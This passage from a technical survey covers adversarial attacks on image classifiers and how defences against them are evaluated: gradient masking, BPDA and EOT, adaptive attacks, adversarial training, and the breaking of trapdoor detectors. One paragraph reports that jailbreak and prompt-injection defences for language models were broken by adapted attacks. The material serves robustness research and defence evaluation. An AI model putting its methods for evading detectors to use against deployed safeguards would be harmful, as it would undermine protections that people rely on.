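Several detectors failed before anyone adapted an attack to them. The network that reads inner layers caught 99 percent of images from simple attacks such as FGSM, but did much worse against the unmodified C&W attack. Others raised too many false alarms to be useful. The detector based on principal components of inner layers, which chains several tests together, wrongly rejected 92 percent of clean MNIST images.

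Results on MNIST could also be misleading. Principal components are the directions in which the training images vary, ordered from most to least variation, and adversarial digits had unusually large values on the last ones. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border pixels, which are nearly always exactly zero in MNIST because the digits sit in the middle of the frame. The attack had made these pixels slightly positive. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such border.

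Keeping the detector's weights secret gave little extra protection. Carlini and Wagner simulated an attacker with limited knowledge by splitting the training data in half, attacking a model trained on one half and testing the resulting examples on a model trained on the other. Against the extra-class defence, 98 percent of the examples transferred, the same share as with no defence, and the average distance rose only from 5.1 to 5.3. For the density detector, 5 percent of the training data was enough for an equally good attack.

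Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten defences that they had not completely broken. On CIFAR-10, it raised the distance between an original image and its adversarial version about fivefold. Even so, a change of 1.1 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image alters each colour value by only about 2 percent of its range, which people do not notice.

### Gradient masking and how to get round it

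A well-chosen loss doesn't help if its gradient is useless. Gradient masking can happen by accident, as with defensive distillation. Athalye and colleagues use the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where the design of the defence makes masking unavoidable. They examined nine defences that claimed white-box robustness and had been accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partly, within each defence's own threat model. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and their claims held up.

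Some defences shatter the gradient by adding a step that has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the brightness to 0.69 leaves the code unchanged, while raising it past 0.70 turns the seventh digit into a one. The slope is therefore zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined.

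The way round this is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence to see what the network answers, but replaces the awkward step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For thermometer encoding, a ramp can stand in for each jump. Many defences instead use a step $g$ that cleans the image and leaves it nearly unchanged, so the attacker can pretend that $g$ does nothing:

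$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}.$$

Each step of BPDA is slightly wrong, but the attack still makes progress over many steps. Thermometer encoding had a reported accuracy of 50 percent on CIFAR-10 at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.031, against an attack its designers had built for it, but BPDA reduced the accuracy to zero.

Other defences make the gradient random. One resizes each image by a random amount and pads it at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one choice may be wrong for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many random choices $r_1,\dots,r_n$ at every step:

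$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r[f(x,r)] \approx \frac{\nabla_x f(x,r_1)+\dots+\nabla_x f(x,r_n)}{n}.$$

The paper that proposed the resizing defence reported 32.8 percent accuracy under an attack that used a small fixed set of patterns, and called a larger attack computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce accuracy to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten.

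Very long computations can make gradients vanish or explode. Defense-GAN, for example, runs an optimisation loop to replace each image with the nearest one that an image generator can produce. An attacker can avoid differentiating through the loop by searching only among the generator's own images, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The real loop altered them, so Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead. It succeeded on 45 percent of images, making Defense-GAN the one defence they broke only partly.

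Combining adversarial training with a defence that masks gradients can leave a model less robust than adversarial training alone. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a claimed accuracy of 80 percent, but BPDA cut it to 30 percent, well below the roughly 50 percent that adversarial training achieved by itself. The model had trained against an attack that the encoding weakened, so it never learned to resist a strong one. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that combinations of weak defences and detectors gave little more protection than their individual parts.

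### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests of their own

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported that the share of defences their designers had tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and still got round every one with existing techniques. The designers of twelve replied and confirmed the results.

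In several cases, the loss used in the designers' own attack did not measure what an attacker needs. One defence trains a separate detector for each class and picks the class whose detector gives the highest score, rejecting the image if that score is too low. Its designers' adaptive attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the correct class scores 2 and the best wrong class scores 1. Raising every score by 3 increases the loss from 1 to 4, but the correct class still has the higher score, 5 to 4. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack, which was not true of this loss.

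They replaced it with a loss that handles one target $t$ at a time:

$$L(x') = \begin{cases} h_t(x')-\max_{i\ne t}h_i(x') & \text{if this lead is below } \kappa\\ h_t(x') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The attack first makes the classifier predict the target class, then raises that class's score until the defence accepts the image. Tramèr and colleagues had at first expected this defence to resist their attacks, but they reduced its robust accuracy from 55 to 37 percent by trying every wrong class as the target, with the defence set to reject 5 percent of clean images. They doubted that a better attack would lower it much further, since doubling the steps and adding random restarts reduced accuracy by only one more percentage point.

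Other errors came from mishandling a defence's randomness. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. Its original evaluation used BPDA but did not average over the deletions, which left 35 percent accuracy. Averaging 40 gradients per step cut this to 15 percent. Mixup Inference blends each image with randomly chosen others. Its original evaluation did average, but over finished adversarial examples from attacks that had each done poorly, and reported about 57 percent accuracy. Following the gradient through the blending step reduced this to 43.9 percent, barely above the 42.5 percent of the same model without the defence.

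The *k*-Winners-Take-All defence is designed to mask its gradients. It keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so tiny changes to the image change the output abruptly. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out these changes by averaging gradients at 20,000 random points around the image. Their attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from a claimed 50 percent to 0.16 percent.

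BPDA also has limits. One detector perturbs each input again to see how it reacts, and its designers had applied BPDA to a complicated loss with four terms. Tramèr and colleagues warn that BPDA suits functions that are already almost differentiable, and they broke the detector with a simpler search.

They also urge researchers not to reuse their attacks as templates, because someone can always design a weak defence that stops one particular attack. AutoAttack only partly broke two defences that their own attacks broke completely, and it cannot be run directly on detectors. They concluded that no automatic tool could replace an attack designed by hand, though others have since tried to automate the work.

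### Checking the attack itself

A failed attack may mean that the defence works or that the attack has a fault. Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues list checks that can reveal a fault:

| Check | Reason |
|---|---|
| An attack with no budget succeeds every time | The attacker could simply submit a genuine image of another class |
| A larger budget never lowers the success rate | Every change allowed before is still allowed |
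| Many steps do at least as well as one | A repeated attack that loses to a single step has probably got stuck |
| Doubling the steps gains almost nothing | If it gains a lot, the attack stopped too early |
| White-box attacks beat black-box attacks | A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can |
| Random guessing finds nothing that gradients miss | If it does, the gradients are pointing the wrong way |
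| The attack works once the randomness is fixed | If it still fails, randomness is not what stopped it |

The original results for thermometer encoding contained evidence of masking. The white-box attack left 80 percent accuracy, while examples transferred from another model left only 67 percent. The C&W implementation in the ART toolbox fails the first check. Mixup Inference failed a related check. For one adversarially trained model, the adaptive attack in its original evaluation did about as well as an attack that ignored the defence, a sign that the adaptive attack had not been properly adapted.

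Passing the checks proves little by itself. Carlini and colleagues expect some useless defences would pass them all. They also say some of the strongest known defences do not meet every item on their longer checklist. The comparison with black-box attacks is less informative for randomised defences, because randomness tends to defeat current black-box attacks as well.

### How much the attacker may know

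All of these white-box tests assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, an assumption that comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs advised that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtained the system, as long as the key remained secret. Claude Shannon later put the point as "the enemy knows the system".

Carlini and colleagues set two conditions for what a machine learning defence may keep secret. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily if it leaks, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract any information about it. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions. A fixed random vector added to the network's output fails the second, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output.

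The opposing view is that real attackers often know less and are less capable. *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) objects that modern cryptography treats the attacker as an "omnipotent programmer" who will find any attack that exists, when real attackers have limited ability to reason and program. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) tests nine defences against adaptive black-box attacks to see whether defences broken by white-box attackers might still hold against weaker ones. After Athalye and colleagues broke a defence that rebuilds images from patches of clean ones, its designers told them that it might be stronger against an attacker who lacked full details of that process.

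Both sides can cite Kerckhoffs's principle, because they can define the key differently. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposes a defence with a public algorithm and a secret key, and limits its claim to attackers who lack the key. Athalye and colleagues also accept that a defender may keep the weights secret, provided the attacker knows the architecture and training method and can query the model.

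Secrecy about the method itself is harder to justify. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) acknowledges that hiding how a well-built system works can slow attackers, but says it is risky as the main protection. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) argues against such secrecy from economics and human behaviour, and models one of its arguments, that attackers may learn of a hidden flaw long before most defenders do.

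The claim a test supports depends on what the attacker knew. If strong adaptive attacks fail with full knowledge of the defence, the designer can claim resistance to those attacks within the stated budget, including when the attacker knows less. If the tests withheld a secret from the attacker, the claim covers only attackers who don't know it, and no longer holds if the secret leaks. Breaking the defence using the secret does not refute this narrower claim, but it shows the damage a leak could do. In both cases the attack has to be adaptive, because a test against an attacker unaware of the defence supports almost no claim about security. Carlini and Wagner ran such tests in 2017 only to show that some defences failed even against an attacker that weak. They later regretted not making this explicit, and discouraged other researchers from citing their paper to support such tests.

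### Testing since 2025

The improvement that Tramèr and colleagues saw in 2020 has not carried over to newer kinds of defence. Many of these protect language models from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety rules, and from prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material the model reads. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that several had been published without being tested against an adaptive attack. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), about Google's language model, reports that many academic evaluations use non-adaptive attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adapted attacks fully or substantially broke twelve such defences.

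Tests of backdoor defences have a similar gap. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate these defences, researchers test only a small fraction of them against recent attacks, and the newest of the five most common test attacks dates from 2021. An old attack can still be a fair test if someone adapts it to the defence, so this is weaker evidence of poor testing than the lack of adaptive attacks in the prompt-injection papers.

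The record of broken defences is longer for image classifiers. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences against adversarial examples that later analysis showed to be ineffective, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle of defences being proposed and then broken. Neither the count nor the description shows how many designers now run a good adaptive test before they publish.

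Some new evaluations adapt the attack but limit what the attacker knows. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests defences for AI agents that browse the web. Its adaptive attacker knows a defence's prompts and decision rules but has no access to weights or gradients. It gets at most ten rounds of queries to refine each attack. Athalye and colleagues objected to artificial limits on an attacker's computing effort, and a defence that survives ten rounds may well fail against an attacker allowed more.

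## Training on adversarial examples

Adversarial training puts an attack inside the training loop. When Goodfellow and colleagues first reported success with it, they were testing the network with the same one-step attack they had trained it on. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained on PGD instead, and wrote the defender's aim as one formula:

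$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} J(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the change $\delta$ within the budget that raises the training error $J$ the most, with the weights $\theta$ fixed. The outer minimum is the defender's problem of finding weights that keep this worst-case error low on average over the data.

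In practice, adversarial training gives evidence of robustness but no guarantee, because PGD finds a high error that may not be the highest. If the defender could solve the inner problem exactly, and the highest error on an image were low enough, no change within the budget would fool the network on that image.

### One training step

Each training step starts with a small batch of images and their labels. For each image, the defender picks a random point within the budget and runs a few steps of PGD from there. The defender then computes the error on the altered images, works out how it depends on the weights, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The defender must run a new attack for the next batch because the network has changed.

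The two-pixel linear model used earlier to illustrate the C&W attack shows both halves of the step. The true class's lead is $3x_1+4x_2-4.3$, which equals 2 when both pixels are at 0.9. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3, the inner attack lowers both pixels to 0.6, which reduces the lead to −0.1 and raises the training error, $\ln(1+e^{-\text{lead}})$, from 0.13 to 0.74. One weight update with a learning rate of 0.2 then changes the lead formula to $3.063x_1+4.063x_2-4.195$. The lead on the altered image is now 0.08, and no change within the budget can make the model misclassify this image. More than half of the gain comes from the constant, which raises this class's lead on every image, so the batches also need images of the other class.

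The update treats the altered image as fixed, although the most damaging alteration changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the function is smooth and the inner maximum is exact. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds for these networks, but the adversarial error still fell steadily during their training runs.

They also found that the network has to be large enough. A robust boundary must keep every image in a box around each training image on the correct side, so it needs a more complicated shape than a boundary that only separates the training images. Small networks that could learn MNIST from clean images predicted the same digit for every image when trained against PGD.

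### When the inner attack is too weak

PGD makes training expensive, so a cheaper inner attack is tempting. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained the same kind of CIFAR-10 network with several inner attacks and a budget of 8/255, or about 3 percent of the pixel range. They then tested each network with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starting points:

| Inner attack during training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
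|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.46 | 50.69 |

The network with the highest clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) in the table has no robustness at all, so clean accuracy does not indicate robustness here. The network classified no image correctly under PGD, so a smallest-change attack such as C&W would also succeed within this budget if it searched well enough under $L_\infty$.

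Wong and colleagues call the failure catastrophic overfitting. A reasonably robust network loses all its robustness to PGD within a couple of passes through the training data, while appearing to get better at resisting FGSM. In a run plotted in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), this happened around the thirteenth pass. The network overfits to the attack rather than to the training images, so its accuracy under PGD collapses on the training images too.

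FGSM from the original image moves each pixel by the full budget or not at all. Wong and colleagues suggest that the network learns to resist only those changes, and they found that PGD tended to beat the failed networks with changes between these two extremes. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes this failure as gradient masking, in which the network learns to make its gradient useless to a one-step attack. The two explanations are compatible, and in both cases the defender has trained the network to beat a particular attack.

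A random start exposes the network to more varied changes, but the problem returns if the step is too large (fourth row of the table). The failure is easy to detect. Wong and colleagues ran five steps of PGD on a single training batch after each pass and stopped training when accuracy dropped. With this check, the first network in the table reached 38.86 percent accuracy under PGD instead of zero.

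Later remedies have not fully solved the problem. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) describes several, including N-FGSM, which adds stronger noise and no longer forces the result back inside the budget. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tested N-FGSM on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, and found that it stayed within about a point of ten-step PGD training at three budgets. At the largest budget, N-FGSM fell to zero under AutoAttack, while PGD training kept 4.13 percent. *SORA* (2026) still includes plain FGSM training as a baseline for judging whether newer methods avoid the collapse.

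### How the first results held up

Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with seven steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255, then attacked it in several ways within the same budget:

| Attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3 |
| PGD examples transferred from a separately trained copy | 64.2 |
| FGSM | 56.1 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0 |
| C&W loss, 30 steps | 46.8 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8 |

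For the C&W row, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss instead of the full attack, which searches for the smallest change and the best weight $c$. Many papers on adversarial training use the label in this way. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) also reports a 30-step $L_\infty$ version. A "C&W" column of this kind mostly tests whether PGD with a different loss finds adversarial examples that ordinary PGD misses. In Mądry and colleagues' results, it did slightly worse than ordinary PGD.

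On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, adding steps and starting points to the attack lowered accuracy more than changing the loss did. With 40 steps and one starting point each, the network kept 94.0 percent accuracy against the C&W loss and 93.2 percent against PGD. With 100 steps and 20 starting points, PGD reduced accuracy to 89.3 percent.

The CIFAR-10 figure has since fallen slightly further, to 44.04 percent under AutoAttack on RobustBench, which lists the model's clean accuracy as 87.14 percent. The fast-trained model from Wong and colleagues scores 43.21 percent. Both models lost two or three points, whereas most of the defences that Athalye and colleagues examined lost all the robustness they had claimed.

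One reason is that adversarial training adds no detector, encoding or random step for an attacker to remove, and the finished network is an ordinary one with a usable gradient. Mądry and colleagues also checked whether PGD was missing much stronger attacks. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the loss values it reached were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. These values were also much lower in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones. The researchers therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better than PGD. AutoAttack's small further gain on CIFAR-10 is consistent with this conjecture, although AutoAttack is partly made of improved versions of PGD.

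The inner attack matters as much as the training. A network can learn to mask the gradient that its training attack uses, as happened with FGSM training. Tramèr and colleagues broke the gradient-masking *k*-Winners-Take-All defence even when it was combined with adversarial training. The approach that has lasted combines an ordinary network with a strong inner attack.

### The current leaders

The best CIFAR-10 result on RobustBench in April 2026 was 73.71 percent robust accuracy at 8/255, with 93.68 percent clean accuracy. The model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks it first. Training took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations and used 300 million synthetic images, compared with the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. An ordinary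 network on the same leaderboard has 94.78 percent clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy. Four entries that rely mainly on other ideas, such as regularisation or clustering, score between 0 and 1.35 percent.

The leading CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench has 75.22 percent clean accuracy and 42.66 percent robust accuracy. For ImageNet, the leaderboard limits perturbations to 4/255, half the CIFAR limit. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reported a record robust accuracy of 71.0 percent on ImageNet under AutoAttack with an $L_\infty$ limit, using a model with a billion parameters trained on a billion images.

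MeanSparse adds an operation to a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal features. Applied to the leading CIFAR-10 model, it raised the score under AutoAttack to 75.28 percent. RobustBench then recorded an attack that used BPDA to get a gradient through the added operation, and the score dropped to 73.10 percent, below that of the same model without MeanSparse. The same thing happened with two other models, one of them on CIFAR-100. The added operation seems to have hidden part of the gradient without giving real protection. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still ranks MeanSparse first using the uncorrected figure.

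### Attacks outside the training conditions

A network trained under one norm and budget learns to resist only changes within that budget, measured in that norm. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network did well at every $L_\infty$ budget up to 0.3, the one used in training, but its accuracy fell sharply just above 0.3.

Changing the norm is a different problem, because neither norm's set of allowed changes contains the other's. RobustBench's $L_2$ budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 lets an attacker change a single colour value by 0.5, about 16 times the $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255. If the attacker spreads the same budget evenly over the image, each value changes by only 0.009, well within that limit. Training under $L_\infty$ therefore covers some $L_2$ attacks but not others, and the C&W attack can concentrate its change wherever the network is weakest.

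*Auto-ART* (2026) runs C&W and other attacks under several norms on ten $L_\infty$-trained models from RobustBench and argues that testing under a single norm misses the worst failures. Larger models seem to generalise better to norms they weren't trained on. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* reports that its $L_\infty$-trained models beat the previous best by about 14 points under $L_2$ and 13 under $L_1$ (the sum of the sizes of all the changes).

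### The price in accuracy and computation

Estimates of the lost clean accuracy depend heavily on the comparison. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. Where he had a figure for exactly the same architecture, the average loss was:

| Dataset and budget | Loss of clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 0.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 7.9 |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | 8.5 |
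| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 14.0 |

The loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 under $L_\infty$ grows to 12 points when compared with the best ordinary classifier of any design, but that figure includes differences in architecture as well as the effect of adversarial training. The loss looks much smaller at the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, where Bartoldson and colleagues' model is only 1.1 points behind the listed ordinary network, though their model is also larger and was trained on far more images.

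Defenders can, to some extent, trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy or the reverse. One RobustBench entry mixes a robust classifier with an ordinary one and reaches 95.23 percent clean accuracy but 68.06 percent robust accuracy.

According to Bartoldson and colleagues, the usual ten-step inner attack makes each training step take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Wong and colleagues' main contribution was to reduce this computation. They reached 45 percent accuracy under PGD in six minutes on one graphics card, using FGSM from a random start and general techniques for faster training. The general techniques account for much of the saving, since with them, seven-step PGD training reached the same accuracy in about 17 minutes. Mądry and colleagues' original code took more than 80 hours on the same hardware.

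Longer training can also make a network less robust. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows a network whose robust accuracy on test images peaked just after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell significantly as training continued. This effect, called robust overfitting, differs from catastrophic overfitting in that it also affects networks trained with PGD. It is probably one reason why large numbers of new images help so much.

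### Whether scale can close the gap

The case for scale rests on steady gains in robust accuracy, which rose on CIFAR-10 from 44 percent for Mądry and colleagues' model to almost 74 percent by 2024. Every model in the current top ten uses synthetic images in its training. The quality of these images seems to matter as well as their number. RobustBench lists two networks of the same design, one from 2021 trained with 100 million synthetic images and one from 2023 trained with 20 million from a better generator. The first scores 63.38 percent and the second 67.31 percent, though the training recipes may differ in other ways. Bartoldson and colleagues also found that earlier work had used computation inefficiently. With the same computing budget as the previous record holder, a network less than a third of its size scored about one point higher.

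The same researchers also provide the best evidence for a ceiling. They trained networks of different sizes on different amounts and qualities of synthetic data and fitted formulas to the results. With perfect synthetic images, one of these reduces to

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images and $L$ the remaining error. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ stays. Converted into accuracy, the formula levels off near 90 percent. Getting close to that would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

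To explain the last ten percent of errors, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that their best model got wrong, and on average they got about 64 percent right. If people would correctly label every image that the model got right, human accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46 percent, very close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning that the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or turned it into a convincing picture of something else.

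This study is small, and the participants also mislabelled some of the clean versions, so the attack can't account for all their mistakes. Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate of $10^{30}$ operations also extrapolates about a billionfold from the largest model they trained, using a single family of architectures. A more efficient architecture or training method could change the estimate a great deal, and they call for both.

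The ceiling, if it is real, is largely due to the benchmark, which keeps the original label even when the picture no longer matches it. Removing the invalid images raises the model's score to 79.49 percent and the human estimate to 96.46 percent, leaving a gap of 17 points that bad test images don't explain. Scale has narrowed the gap, but by these estimates, closing it without better methods would take far too much compute. Commercial systems have not closed it either. In 2026, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* used ordinary PGD on public models to mislead the leading vision-language models, and described robustness to such images as largely unsolved.

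## Detecting attacks by the traces they leave

A detector leaves the classifier's mistakes in place and tries to reject the inputs that exploit them. The ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested in 2017 looked for traces that attacks leave by accident, and most failed once the attacker tried to hide the trace as well as change the label. Some later designers planted the trace themselves, so they knew exactly what to look for. Others still relied on accidental traces but chose ones that seemed hard to remove without creating another.

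A detection rate means little without the false positive rate, the share of clean inputs that the detector wrongly flags. Many papers also report the AUC, which is the chance that a detector scores a random attack above a random clean input. Guessing gives 0.5. Even a detector with good figures can raise mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose one input in a thousand is an attack, and a detector catches 95 percent of attacks with a false positive rate of 5 percent. Out of a million inputs, it flags 950 attacks and 49,950 clean inputs, so about 98 percent of its alarms are false.

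### How a trapdoor works

Shan and colleagues plant the trace with the same technique an attacker would use to plant a backdoor. The defender picks a label $t$ to protect and a trigger $\Delta$, which in their simplest version is a square of six by six pixels in the bottom right-hand corner, filled with random values. Stamping an image moves each pixel in the square a tenth of the way towards the pattern. A pixel of brightness 0.5 under a pattern value of 1 becomes 0.55. The defender then trains the network on clean and stamped images together, minimising

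$$J(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,J(\theta,x+\Delta,t).$$

The first term keeps the network accurate on clean images, and the second trains it to give any stamped image the label $t$. Each of their models gave that label to more than 97 percent of stamped test images.

Next the defender records the activation signature. Let $h(x)$ be the list of activations that an image $x$ produces at a late layer, by default the last one before the softmax. The signature is the average over many stamped images:

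$$\phi=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h(x+\Delta)\big].$$

When a new image arrives and the network labels it $t$, the detector measures the angle between its activations and the signature, and rejects the image if

$$\cos\big(h(x),\phi\big)=\frac{h(x)\cdot\phi}{\|h(x)\|\,\|\phi\|}>\tau.$$

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It does not depend on their magnitudes, so doubling every activation leaves it unchanged. The defender sets the threshold $\tau$ from clean images. For a false positive rate of 5 percent, $\tau$ is the value below which 95 percent of clean images score.

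To protect every label, the defender plants one trapdoor for each. Each trapdoor consists of five small squares scattered over the image. The defender then compares each input with the signature of the label the network gives it. Shan and colleagues put 1,283 trapdoors into one face-recognition network.

C&W and PGD both follow the gradient towards a low error on the target label, and the trapdoor creates a region of low error that the search can reach from almost any image. A search that ends there produces a working adversarial example, but the example's activations resemble the signature, so the defence can detect it.

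Shan and colleagues support this with two theorems, which prove less than the defence needs. The first shows that if the trigger works with probability at least $1-\mu$ on any image, then an attack whose activations are very close to those of a stamped image also succeeds with at least that probability. The second extends this to attackers whose images differ somewhat from the defender's. Resembling the trapdoor is therefore enough for an attack to succeed. A defender needs the converse, that every successful attack resembles the trapdoor. Shan and colleagues say they have not proved this, and their evidence for it is experimental.

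### What the trapdoors caught

They tested the defence on MNIST, CIFAR-10, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes (GTSRB) and photographs of 1,283 people taken from YouTube. With every label protected and a false positive rate of 5 percent, the detector caught these percentages of attacks:

| Dataset | C&W | Elastic Net | PGD | BPDA | SPSA | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.8 | 98.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94.1 |
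| Traffic signs | 95.6 | 96.5 | 98.1 | 97.6 | 97.2 | 98.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 100 | 99.4 | 100 | 97.3 |
| Faces | 98.7 | 98.2 | 100 | 97.5 | 96.3 | 94.8 |

Elastic Net is a variant of C&W that also penalises the $L_1$ size of the change, and SPSA estimates the gradient by taking small random steps. The BPDA column adds little to the PGD column, because a trapdoored network has no non-differentiable operation for BPDA to approximate.

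The trapdoors reduced clean accuracy by about one percentage point at most. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 87.3 to 86.9 percent. The detector also worked on high-confidence examples, which had defeated an earlier detector based on the local geometry of activations. When Shan and colleagues raised the C&W margin $\kappa$ from 0 to 50, the earlier detector's success rate fell below 2 percent on all four datasets, while the trapdoors still caught at least 97 percent of the examples. This fits their account of how trapdoors work, because an attack that searches for a larger margin is more likely to follow the strong route that the trapdoor provides.

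None of these attacks took the trapdoor into account, so Shan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about it. These attackers tried to remove the trapdoor from a copy of the model, then used adversarial examples made on that copy against the original. Pruning rarely used neurons cut the copy's accuracy by more than 32 points, and fewer than 5 percent of the resulting examples worked on the original. Training a substitute model on the original's outputs copied the trapdoor too, and the detector caught over 95 percent of the examples made on the substitute.

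An attacker who knew the exact trigger could train a copy of the network to unlearn it. On the traffic-sign model, the detector then recognised only 7.42 percent of the adversarial examples made on the cleaned copy, but no more than 6.7 percent of such examples worked on a trapdoored model in any of the tests. Even when the examples were made on a perfect copy of the network from before the trapdoor was added, 3 percent or less transferred.

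These transfer results are weaker evidence than they look. Tramèr and colleagues warn that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, and that two networks with the same design can be very different internally if their training started from different weights. Shan and colleagues also don't list a raised margin among their C&W settings, although a higher margin helps C&W examples transfer. An attacker who has the trapdoored model's weights doesn't need transfer, and can attack that model directly while steering away from the signature.

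### Carlini's partial break

Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, attacked the honeypot defence developed by Shan and colleagues. He approached them after a conference accepted their paper, and they gave him early access to their code. By his account, they had reported an AUC of at least 0.97 against all earlier attacks, and 0.76 against the strongest adaptive attack, even when that attack had a budget 6.3 times larger. He kept to the original $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

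His first attack put both aims into one loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; J(\theta,x+\delta,y)-\lambda\cos\big(h(x+\delta),\phi\big).$$

The first term of the loss makes the network misclassify the image, and the second lowers the image's similarity to the signature. Carlini found by trial and error that a weight of 5 was too small, 10 was too large and 8 worked. After 100 gradient steps per image, the detector's AUC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Shan and colleagues had tried an attack of the same form, and Carlini could not explain why it had failed. A designer's failed adaptive attack can therefore be weak evidence that the defence is robust, even when the attack uses the right loss.

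A fixed weight wastes budget that could go towards fooling the detector, because the search keeps raising the classification error after the label has changed. Carlini's second attack therefore alternates between the two goals. While the network still gives the correct label, the attack takes a step that raises the classification error. Once the label is wrong, it takes steps that lower the similarity to the signature until the label is correct again.

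The two kinds of step can undo each other. If the direction that changes the label also makes the image more similar to the signature, the search goes back and forth and makes little progress. Carlini's remedy is to remove from the first kind of step any part that affects the detector. Let $g_x$ be the gradient of the classification error and $g_d$ the gradient of the similarity. The step is then

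$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(\delta+\eta\Big(g_x-\frac{g_d\cdot g_x}{\|g_d\|^2}\,g_d\Big)\Big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The fraction measures how much of $g_x$ points along $g_d$, and subtracting that much leaves a direction orthogonal to $g_d$. A small enough step in this direction changes the classification error while leaving the similarity almost unchanged.

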